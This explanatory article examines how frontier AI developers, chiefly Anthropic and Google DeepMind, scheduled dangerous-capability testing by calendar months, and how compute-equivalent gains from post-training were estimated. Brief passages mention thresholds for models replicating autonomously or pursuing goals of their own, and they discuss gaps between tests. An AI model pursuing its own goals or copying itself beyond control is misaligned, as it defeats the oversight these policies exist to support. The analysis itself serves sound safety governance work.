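# Calendar Time as a Proxy for AI Capability Gains

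## What does it mean to measure AI progress in calendar time?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Models keep improving after a test, so the result goes out of date, and the developer needs a rule for when to test again. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included such a rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which sets out how the company will manage the risk of catastrophe from its own products. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, required a full round of tests once six months of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. The policy measured this accumulation "in calendar time, since we do not yet have a metric" that would estimate the effect more precisely. Calendar time here is a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of one that nobody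 can yet measure.

The clause was one of two ways a model could count as "notably more capable" than the last model to go through full testing. The other was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of progress in training. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full test at any time. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so a model could become due for full testing without any further training.

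In one footnote, Anthropic calls the improvements "a broad category" that includes better prompting and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). In another, it describes ways of combining them into one overall metric as "an ongoing area of research". So the months were a stopgap by the company's own account. Anthropic had earlier used three months instead of six, and it has since dropped the clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now calls for a published risk report every three to six months.

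### What a developer can count

A language model gets most of its general ability from pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns from a large amount of data. Developers can measure the work in this stage in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to Orca, a small model from that year with 13 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens of training data, which gives roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP.

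A raw count of FLOP doesn't capture better algorithms, which let a developer get more out of the same arithmetic, but effective compute does. Anthropic defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model, on relevant tasks, equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. If a developer doubles the FLOP and also finds methods that make each FLOP twice as effective, effective compute rises fourfold. To estimate the increase, one can plot the baseline's performance against compute, find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score, and divide that by the baseline's compute. Anthropic planned to do this during pre-training, using a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science. It also called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace it, so the rule's only metric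 was unsettled.

After pre-training comes everything the clock had to cover. A post-training enhancement is any technique applied after that stage that makes a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

- **Tools:** teaching the model to use a web browser or a calculator.
- **Prompting:** changing the input, for instance by including a few solved examples.
- **Scaffolding:** programs that pass work between copies of the model, as AI agents do.
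- **Solution choice:** generating many answers and picking one. If fifty attempts at a sum give 5 and twenty give 4, the system submits 5.
- **Data:** producing better material for fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples.

These add little or nothing to training FLOP. Orca's developers fine-tuned it on explanations written by larger models, using about 2.5 percent of its original training compute. It then roughly matched ChatGPT in a broad range of tests, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train, a factor they call the compute-equivalent gain. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in design and training data, and the estimate for ChatGPT is uncertain. Still, a developer who tracked only training FLOP would have missed most of the improvement.

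Testers face the same problem with elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and warns that tests without this effort may significantly understate dangerous abilities. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may look harmless until someone finds a prompt that gets around the refusals. METR also quotes OpenAI's policy, which treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

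A test result therefore reflects what the testers could get out of the model with the techniques available at the time. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, may stay the same while its users find better prompts, build better agent software and connect better tools. Many of those users work outside the company, since the techniques require few resources. The best argument for including a calendar interval in the policy is that a developer cannot log every improvement other people make in how its model is used, but it can be fairly sure that some will appear within six months.

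### Trigger, axis and unit

People use time in three different ways when they talk about AI progress, and each asks something different of the clock.

In Anthropic's clause, time is a trigger: a new round of testing is due once a set period has passed. METR reports that the South Korean company Naver also aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. A time trigger doesn't require the developer to measure capability, only to believe that not too much will change before the next test date.

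Time can also serve as the horizontal axis of a trend. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and plots the best models' scores by release date. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the top score has risen by 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156 six months later, close to the seven-point gain that the trend implies. Among models without such reasoning, the rise was only 6 points a year. Half a year therefore corresponds to a gain of seven points or three, depending on which models the trend includes. Unlike the trigger, this use of time starts with a measurement of capability.

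The third use turns the trend around and makes time the unit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which evaluates AI models for the US government, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

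σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches certainty as ability pulls ahead. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's model came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and that interval is the lag.

CAISI's eight-month figure depends heavily on the tests used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as US models only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because the centre committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them are not public. The lag also varies by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that another Chinese model, released in June 2026, matches a US model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. In cyber operations, where a gain can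 do direct harm, it matches one from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

The estimated lag also depends on how scores are converted into time. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, just under GPT-5, which again gives a lag of a little over eight months. But the best model on the index that week, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 12.5 points higher, and at 14 points a year that gap equals nearly eleven months. Both calculations are reasonable, but they differ because the second assumes a constant rate of progress, while the frontier actually advances in uneven steps.

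Anthropic now uses years as a unit of AI progress. One of the thresholds in its 2026 policy depends on a doubling of the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, baseline progress multiplies effective compute by 9 each year, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. The older clause also used time as a unit, in the phrase "six months' worth", but nobody had set a scale for it by measuring what a typical six months of post-training work contained.

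### From months to capability, and from capability to risk

A car owner with a broken odometer faces a similar difficulty. Wear depends mainly on distance, so a garage would ideally service the car every 6,000 kilometres. An owner who drives about 1,000 kilometres a month can book a service every six months instead. But if the owner starts delivering parcels and drives 5,000 kilometres a month, the car will cover 30,000 kilometres between services, and the owner won't be able to tell that from the date. Distance is also only a proxy for wear, since towing a trailer over mountain roads is harder on the brakes than driving the same distance on a motorway.

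The six-month clause hides the same two conversions. One runs from time to capability: how much more can a model do after six months of new techniques? The other runs from capability to risk: how much more likely is serious harm once the model can do it? Written as a rough product,

added risk between tests ≈ (risk per unit of capability) × (capability gained per month) × (months).

The developer chooses only the last factor. A fixed number of months can keep the product within bounds only if the other two factors are known at least roughly and stay fairly steady.

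In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements contributed a factor of 3 a year in effective compute from about 2018 to 2024. At that rate, they contribute a factor of √3, or about 1.7, in six months and take about fifteen months to reach a factor of 4, the increase that the compute trigger treated as notable. The six-month interval would have required a test long before post-training gains alone reached that size. Those gains would have to run at a factor of 16 a year to reach a factor of 4 in six months. The interval therefore looks cautious if the informal estimate is anywhere near right, but the policy gives no measurement to support the estimate.

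The step from capability to risk is harder to quantify. Anthropic's policy set capability thresholds in advance, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A small gain just below such a threshold may increase the danger more than a sizeable gain far below it. Anthropic allowed for this in its rules on compute. If a model came out barely under a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. The six-month testing interval had no matching provision, though the officer had a general power to call a test early.

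The policy did require testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and to forecast how far elicitation would improve before the next round. But Anthropic described those forecasts as informal and the future effects as very difficult to estimate. This lack of knowledge led the company to set the interval in months, and it also limited the company's ability to check whether six months was right.

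A safety rule that schedules tests by calendar time can work when progress is uneven, provided the rate stays below some ceiling. A slowdown only means the developer tests more often than necessary, but if progress speeds up, a model can cross a threshold between tests even though the developer is on schedule. Setting the ceiling from past experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace on its index nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, about half a year after that change. At the older pace, the index would rise 2 points in three months; at the newer pace, it would rise 7.5 points in six. These figures overstate the progress that the time interval alone had to cover, because the index reflects pre-training as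 well as later enhancements.

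## Which safety policies tied testing to the calendar, and what became of the rule?

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold jump in effective compute, including during training. It also promised to test them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. This was shorter than the six-month interval of 2025. Google DeepMind and Naver adopted similar schedules. By the spring of 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had dropped their fixed testing intervals, and each now relies largely on its own judgement of whether a model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

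### The buffer behind the three months

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company's models were then at level 2. It promised to pause training if a model came close to level 3 before the matching safeguards were ready.

Serious tests take time, and a model in training can pass the dangerous level between one round and the next. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a model that only just set off the warning to still need about six times its effective compute to reach the level of real concern. A test came due at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that narrowly missed the warning in one round could have at most four times as much by the next. That left a safety margin of a factor of 1.5 while the testers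 worked.

Anthropic stated this buffer only in effective compute, so nobody could say how much of it three months of better prompts and tools would use up. The company later estimated informally that such improvements multiply effective compute by 3 a year. At that rate, three months of improvements multiply it by about 1.3. Combined with a full fourfold increase from training, that makes a factor of 5.3, just inside the buffer. Over six months, the post-training factor is 1.7 and the combined factor is 6.9, which exceeds the buffer. This rough calculation relies on the informal estimate and assumes that the two kinds of gain multiply, but it suggests that three months suited the original buffer and six would have been too long.

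Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included better fine-tuning techniques, so in principle a gain from fine-tuning already counted towards the compute trigger's factor of four. In practice, the company planned to track effective compute through measures such as the model's error in predicting held-back text. A better web browser or agent program does not change that error, and the three-month rule was meant to catch such improvements.

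The policy also limited post-training work by cost. A model belonged at level 3 if it already had the dangerous abilities, or if someone could bring them out with techniques costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. That limit covers what a thief could do with existing methods on a modest budget, but not methods that nobody has invented yet, and Anthropic admitted that it was hard to estimate how much those might add.

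If a retest showed that testers had underestimated a model already on sale, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary. It also expected the schedule to tighten over time. At higher safety levels, it might test at every doubling of effective compute, or widen the buffer to allow for the pace of post-training work. Instead, Anthropic kept the compute trigger at a fourfold increase, doubled the time interval, and dropped the buffer.

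### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind was the next company to count months. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, the company said it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and for every "3 months of fine-tuning progress". This was weaker than Anthropic's promise because it stated only an aim. The phrase about fine-tuning is also ambiguous, since it could mean three calendar months or the amount of progress usually made in that time. It isn't clear, for example, whether a month in which a team stopped fine-tuning a model would count.

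Google DeepMind used the same three months to define its safety buffer. It planned a set of "early warning evaluations" that a model should pass before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level (the company's name for a capability threshold). This buffer is harder to apply than a schedule of tests every three months, because the tester has to know how much three months of fine-tuning will improve a model, and Google DeepMind offered no way to find out.

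The buffer was also exactly as wide as the gap between tests. A model that fell just short of the warning level in one round could reach the edge of the critical level by the next, leaving no margin for the time the tests take. Anthropic's plan, which tested at every fourfold increase and had a sixfold buffer, did leave some margin.

### What might three more months bring?

Anthropic put numbers on this question in the same month, in its reflections on its first months under the policy and a test report on Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time. By then it distinguished between red lines, which were abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and yellow lines, which were easier tests that any model with the red-line ability would also pass. For instance, a yellow-line test of whether a model could copy itself and survive online might leave out registering a misspelled web address.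 If a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic had to pause until it had either stronger safeguards or a better test showing that the red line was still some way off.

The testers judged that Claude 3 Opus had crossed no yellow line. They informally estimated that, with three more months of elicitation work and no further pre-training, the model would have a chance of roughly 30 percent of crossing the line for autonomous replication, 30 percent of crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 percent of crossing the line for cyberattacks. The chance of crossing at least one line in any domain is then between 30 and 65 percent, depending on how much these outcomes overlap, and about 53 percent if they are independent.

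Those are high odds for one quarter, and they support the decision to retest a model that has had no new pre-training, but they are only estimates. An Anthropic employee who contributed to them warned that readers were putting too much confidence in the 30 percent, because part of the uncertainty was about which yellow lines the company would have drawn by the next round. According to the test report, the testers had also probably fallen well short of what the model could do, so some of the expected gain would come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

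The forecast had no effect on the schedule either. When the same employee was asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic treated a line as already crossed, he answered that it was reasonable to continue almost regardless of the number, because the yellow lines and the sixfold buffer already allowed a margin. He expected the company to retest early if someone found a technique that looked likely to push a model over a line, which would have been sensible but was not part of the written rule.

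### Three days late

Anthropic doubled the interval between tests on 15 October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company described its first review of how well it had followed its own policy and admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It said that it had used the extra days to improve the tests and that the delay posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track compliance.

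Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that the old policy had defined the testing interval ambiguously. Readers had already asked in May whether the three months included time during training or only time afterwards. The new policy clarified this and extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic adds in the policy's changelog that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

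Three days in three months is an overrun of about 3 percent, which does little to justify doubling the interval. The review contains better reasons. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company said that current techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. If a team is too hurried to use standard prompting methods, it may well learn less from four tests a year than from two good ones.

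These reasons all concern the testers, however. Anthropic cited no evidence that models were improving more slowly after training than it had assumed a year earlier, or that six months of improvement was safe. The interval had started as a proxy for how much a model might improve, but the company now based it on how long a good test takes. Both matter, but needing six months to test a model properly does not slow its improvement.

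The change was larger than it looks, because the three-month limit had probably triggered most of the testing under the old rule. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic assumed that training compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year across the industry and that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8. At that average rate, a developer would take almost seven months to reach a fourfold rise in effective compute, so the three-month limit would normally have run out first. Under the new rule, the two triggers would be reached after about the same time.

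In the same revision, Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer and the rule about 1 percent of training cost. In their place, it required its testers to match the effort it expected of real attackers and to estimate informally how further research might improve a model's results. Anthropic described a precise buffer as an aspiration and acknowledged that the science of testing could not yet support one. The buffer had been the policy's only standard for judging whether a testing interval was short enough.

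An outside critic responded to the new interval the day it was announced, arguing that six months seemed acceptable for the time being but would be too long once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. By then, it would be little comfort that a company had tested a model at some point in the last six months and found it outside the buffer. The critic thought it would be better at that stage to test the final version of each model before release. The critic also disliked the word "routinely", which Anthropic used for the preliminary check on whether a full assessment was due, and wanted a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

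The same critic raised the main argument for the calendar, that testing before every release is costly and delays the release, which tempts companies to rush. The warning is fair, but Anthropic's experience weakens the argument, because the company had rushed its tests under a fixed three-month deadline when no release was involved. The May estimates support the objection. If the 30 percent chance of crossing the autonomy line in one quarter had held for a second, the chance over six months would have been 51 percent.

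### What other developers chose

Few companies followed Anthropic in setting a testing interval in months. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine covered when or how often to test, but METR quotes a fixed interval from only three: Anthropic's, Naver's and Microsoft's. The others tie testing to events or scores.

| Company | What makes a test due |
|---|---|
| Naver | A quarter has passed, or performance has risen sixfold |
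| Microsoft | Six months have passed at most; also during and after pre-training, and before release |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
| Amazon | A new frontier model is in training or near release, or a major update could add to a released model's abilities |
| Magic, a coding start-up | A model scores above 50 percent on the public coding test LiveCodeBench |
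| G42, from the United Arab Emirates | Early tests on a model can't rule out a hazardous ability |

Naver's rule is the closest to Anthropic's original. It is a goal and covers only the risk of losing control of an AI system. Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, reasoning that larger systems usually do better. A trigger based on a sixfold increase in computing would miss most post-training enhancements, so Naver's policy, too, has to rely on scheduled testing to catch them.

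Microsoft says its six-month check is meant to track progress in post-training enhancements, including fine-tuning and tooling. Every model within the policy's scope gets a small check, which the company calls a leading indicator assessment, and only those that show frontier capabilities get a deeper one. This seems a better answer to the problem Anthropic ran into than a longer interval. A company that can't manage a thorough test every three months may still be able to run a short one and save the thorough test for models that do unexpectedly well.

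OpenAI's policy sets no testing interval. According to the passages METR quotes, it applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and to any AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. It applies again if OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it or by releasing the weights, or if a small update brings an unexpectedly large gain. Each of these triggers depends on something OpenAI does or notices. None clearly covers a model that stays the same while outsiders build better agent software around it, although OpenAI accepts that people may get more out of a model later than its testers did. A check every six months would eventually detect those gains.

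### From fixed intervals to judgement

Google DeepMind had dropped its sixfold and three-month aims by September 2025, when it published version 3.0 of its framework. A new frontier model now gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company. Later versions of the model get another only after "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". Since April 2026, the *Frontier Safety Framework* has also required the company to believe that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable before another assessment is needed.

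To decide this, staff compare versions of the model after a post-training run with the last version that went through a full assessment. They look at factors such as the model's size, where it came from, and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run light versions of the early warning tests. If a new training method produces a large jump in capability a week after the last full assessment, staff can catch it at once this way, whereas under a six-month schedule they would not test for it until the next round unless something else triggered an assessment.

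But Google DeepMind attaches no number to "material". It defines a material increase as one that it believes could overturn its view of the risk, such as a new version reaching a critical level that the previous version had not. The full assessment is supposed to find out whether a model has reached that level, so the definition is circular. Light tests reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a company that runs only light tests will miss whatever they are too weak to detect.

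The framework still lets Google DeepMind test more often, or lower its warning thresholds, if progress appears to be outrunning the safety buffer. Those thresholds are meant to allow for a model reaching a critical level before the next full assessment. Without a fixed date for that assessment, it is hard to see how anyone could work out how much margin to leave. The only fixed deadline is for the framework itself, which the company reviews at least once a year.

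Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026 and dropped both the fourfold trigger and the six-month one. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on all the models it has released and on some that only its staff use. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, though it gives no figure for "significantly". It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose much greater risks, either from pursuing goals of its own or from automating research.

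The calendar now governs when Anthropic publishes its risk reports. Each report must include test results for every model it covers, but Anthropic sets no limit on how old those results may be. Since July, a report may also describe the company's position up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff could be thorough without having to add very recent developments at short notice. If the next report then takes the full six months, the latest one can be seven months out of date before it is replaced. The additional analyses are meant to cover that gap, and they depend on Anthropic recognising a significant increase when it happens.

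Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite as a whole and did not single out the six-month clause. It said its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but testing couldn't establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, the clearest case, the company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

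If a decisive study takes longer than the gap between one model and the next, its result will be out of date by the time it arrives, however often the policy calls for a test. A shorter testing interval leaves even less time for the study, while a longer one lets more untested improvement build up.

Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with measurement. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the company doubted that it could put the strongest safeguards in place alone. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

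Reactions to the rewrite were divided. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account, expects such anger but points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a middle position. It welcomes the risk reports for their openness but notes that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report, and it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

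On the narrower matter of testing, the critics have the stronger case, because outsiders could check a calendar deadline however well it tracked capability. Anthropic could admit to being three days late in 2024 because its policy set a deadline. No one will ever be able to show a delay that precisely when the rule depends on Anthropic noticing a "significantly more capable" model.

### Months in law

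Regulators have kept the fixed interval that the largest developers gave up, though mainly for reporting. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under a passage of the code that METR quotes, a company that signs must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. The company must also complete a full assessment of the model's risks by the same deadline.

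The Code's six-month rule limits how long a company can wait before reassessing a model, but the company must update its report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. This trigger relies on the company's judgement and is almost the test that Google DeepMind now applies to new versions. Between full assessments, the Code calls for lighter tests at points that the company may define by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures.

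California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The default schedule is every three months, the interval Anthropic started with in 2023, but a developer may use another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

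## Why is there no common measure for improvements made after training?

Anthropic counted months because it had no common scale for better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The main attempt at such a scale is still the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute. Davidson and colleagues applied it to fourteen techniques in 2023. It can measure one technique's effect on one model in one test. But a safety policy needs a single figure for all changes since the last round of testing, and the separate gains don't combine into one.

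### From a better score to a multiple of compute

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score, p, on a benchmark.
2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same compute and record the new score, q.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach q.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model gets 40 percent of a set of sums right, and 55 percent with a calculator. If models without a calculator need five times the training compute to reach 55 percent, the calculator's gain is 5. The comparison is fair only if developers trained every model efficiently enough to get the best score its compute allowed.

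The third step is the hard one because nobody wants to train a series of ever larger models just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for pairs in which a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. Such a pair gives a minimum for the gain, because a model without the technique would need more compute than the larger model used to match the small one. Where they found no such pair, they fitted a curve to the scores of models without the technique and used it to estimate C′, in one case from only two data points.

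Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and no tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer 1.5 × 10²², so

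C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the original training. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute, which puts the gain above 7. In translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain was about 1. A single round of fine-tuning therefore produced gains of about 1, more than 7 and more than 20, depending on the test.

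Even the figure of 20 is less certain than it looks. Toolformer is based on GPT-J, which differs from GPT-3 in more than size, and some of the advantage may come from those other differences. A cleaner test would compare models from one family at several sizes, with and without tools.

### What the survey found

Most techniques in the survey have a gain above 5, and several are above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

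| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a trained checker choose | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
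| An agent that explores many possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on coding | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These figures cover computation only. One technique in the survey used about 0.001 percent of the model's training compute, but people had to check 800,000 steps of reasoning by hand. At five seconds a step, that is more than a thousand hours of work.

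InstructGPT has by far the widest range. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that people were likely to prefer. In comparisons by human judges, fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than making the model 30 times larger did, and reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned model by more than making it 130 times larger did. Multiplying the two factors gives 3,900.

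But the judges were scoring the quality that OpenAI had trained for. On three other language benchmarks the gain was still over 130, and on many others it was zero. An average of these gains depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes.

### Why the gains don't add up

The ratio can become huge simply because extra training compute does little for a particular score. For Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific text, Davidson and colleagues' curve gives a gain of 1,200,000 on a test of difficult mathematics and 6 on an easier one. Both figures cover the combined effect of the fine-tuning and a vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these estimates as implausibly high. For agents, the ratio is often undefined. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can.

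Poorly trained comparison models also distort the ratio. The gain of over 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM family, whose largest member had too little training for its size. This understated the benefit of size and so overstated the gain from the prompt. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula produced a meaningless gain of 0.05.

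Many of the estimates are also only minimums. "Over 20" may mean 21 or 200, so a developer can't multiply such figures or track them over time. If a published gain rises from over 9 to over 26, the technique may have improved, or someone may have found a larger model to compare it with.

Techniques also overlap. The developers of AlphaCode, a program-writing system, added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7 percent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2 percent. Three of the six steps lowered the score slightly, and two others accounted for most of the rise. A developer who tested each technique alone and multiplied the gains could get a very different total from the one measured by combining them.

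Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as techniques are combined, but they found too few studies to check. There is better evidence from pre-training, where Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a combined 7.9-fold gain from a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7. Other techniques depend on each other. For example, a checker that picks the best of a hundred answers is useless unless the model gets at least one right.

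The gain also depends on model size, and the direction varies. Small versions of Toolformer did not learn to use their tools well, and step-by-step reasoning usually helps large models more. But the benefit of agent software seems to shrink as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6 to 53.6 percent, depending on the software around the model. For the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2 to 77.6 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the second range covers fewer agent programs and mixes two models. Still, a gain measured on last year's model may not carry over to this year's.

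Some techniques improve performance by using more computation each time someone runs the model. A version of AlphaCode with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so the extra attempts were worth more than a 100-fold increase in training compute. But generating a million attempts takes a thousand times as much compute as generating a thousand with the same model. A company serving millions of customers may find that far too expensive, while an attacker who needs one working answer may not. Any common measure would therefore have to fix a compute budget for use as well as for training, and the right budget differs between threats.

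### Reasoning models, worth ten times the compute or perhaps a hundred

Reasoning models are the most important post-training advance since the survey, and they combine nearly all of these difficulties. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated their compute-equivalent gain. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model that o1 was probably built on.

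Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, Epoch AI's central estimate was about a tenfold gain, with individual results between 1 (no progress) and 100. At the factor of 3 a year that Anthropic informally assumed for post-training work, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress and a hundredfold gain about four. A developer could hardly use a measure this uncertain to determine whether six months' worth of improvement had built up.

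Part of the gain comes from training and part from letting the model think for longer. To separate them, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. The two parts contributed about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each part is a factor of about 3, because the factors multiply. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the older model with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The split also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, and extended thinking increased that by another factor of 10 to 20.

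Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit the curve to and didn't account for improvements in pre-training methods. A very large gain may also correspond to a model that nobody could build, because there isn't enough text to train it on.

The gain was broader than the gains from most earlier techniques. Only about 10 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one that asks the model to guess a photograph's location. Creative writing also barely improved. Mathematics improved most, probably because a computer can check the answers, which gives a clear training signal. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on science questions.

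Reasoning training may also end the period when post-training took little compute, though a developer could at least count the compute it used. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's early reasoning models most likely took less than 20 percent more compute to train than their ordinary counterparts, whereas the techniques of 2023 typically added less than 1 percent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI considers what would happen if reasoning training kept growing as it did between o1 and its successor o3.

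### One base model, several kinds of post-training

The clearest way to measure later improvements is to keep one pretrained model and change only what comes after. METR (2024) did this with GPT-4, using access from OpenAI to both the raw pretrained model and the released versions. METR ran them on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a small website. With the same simple agent software, the raw model succeeded 5 percent of the time and the June 2023 version 30 percent. That 25-point gain is about as large as the one METR's best agent made when it switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

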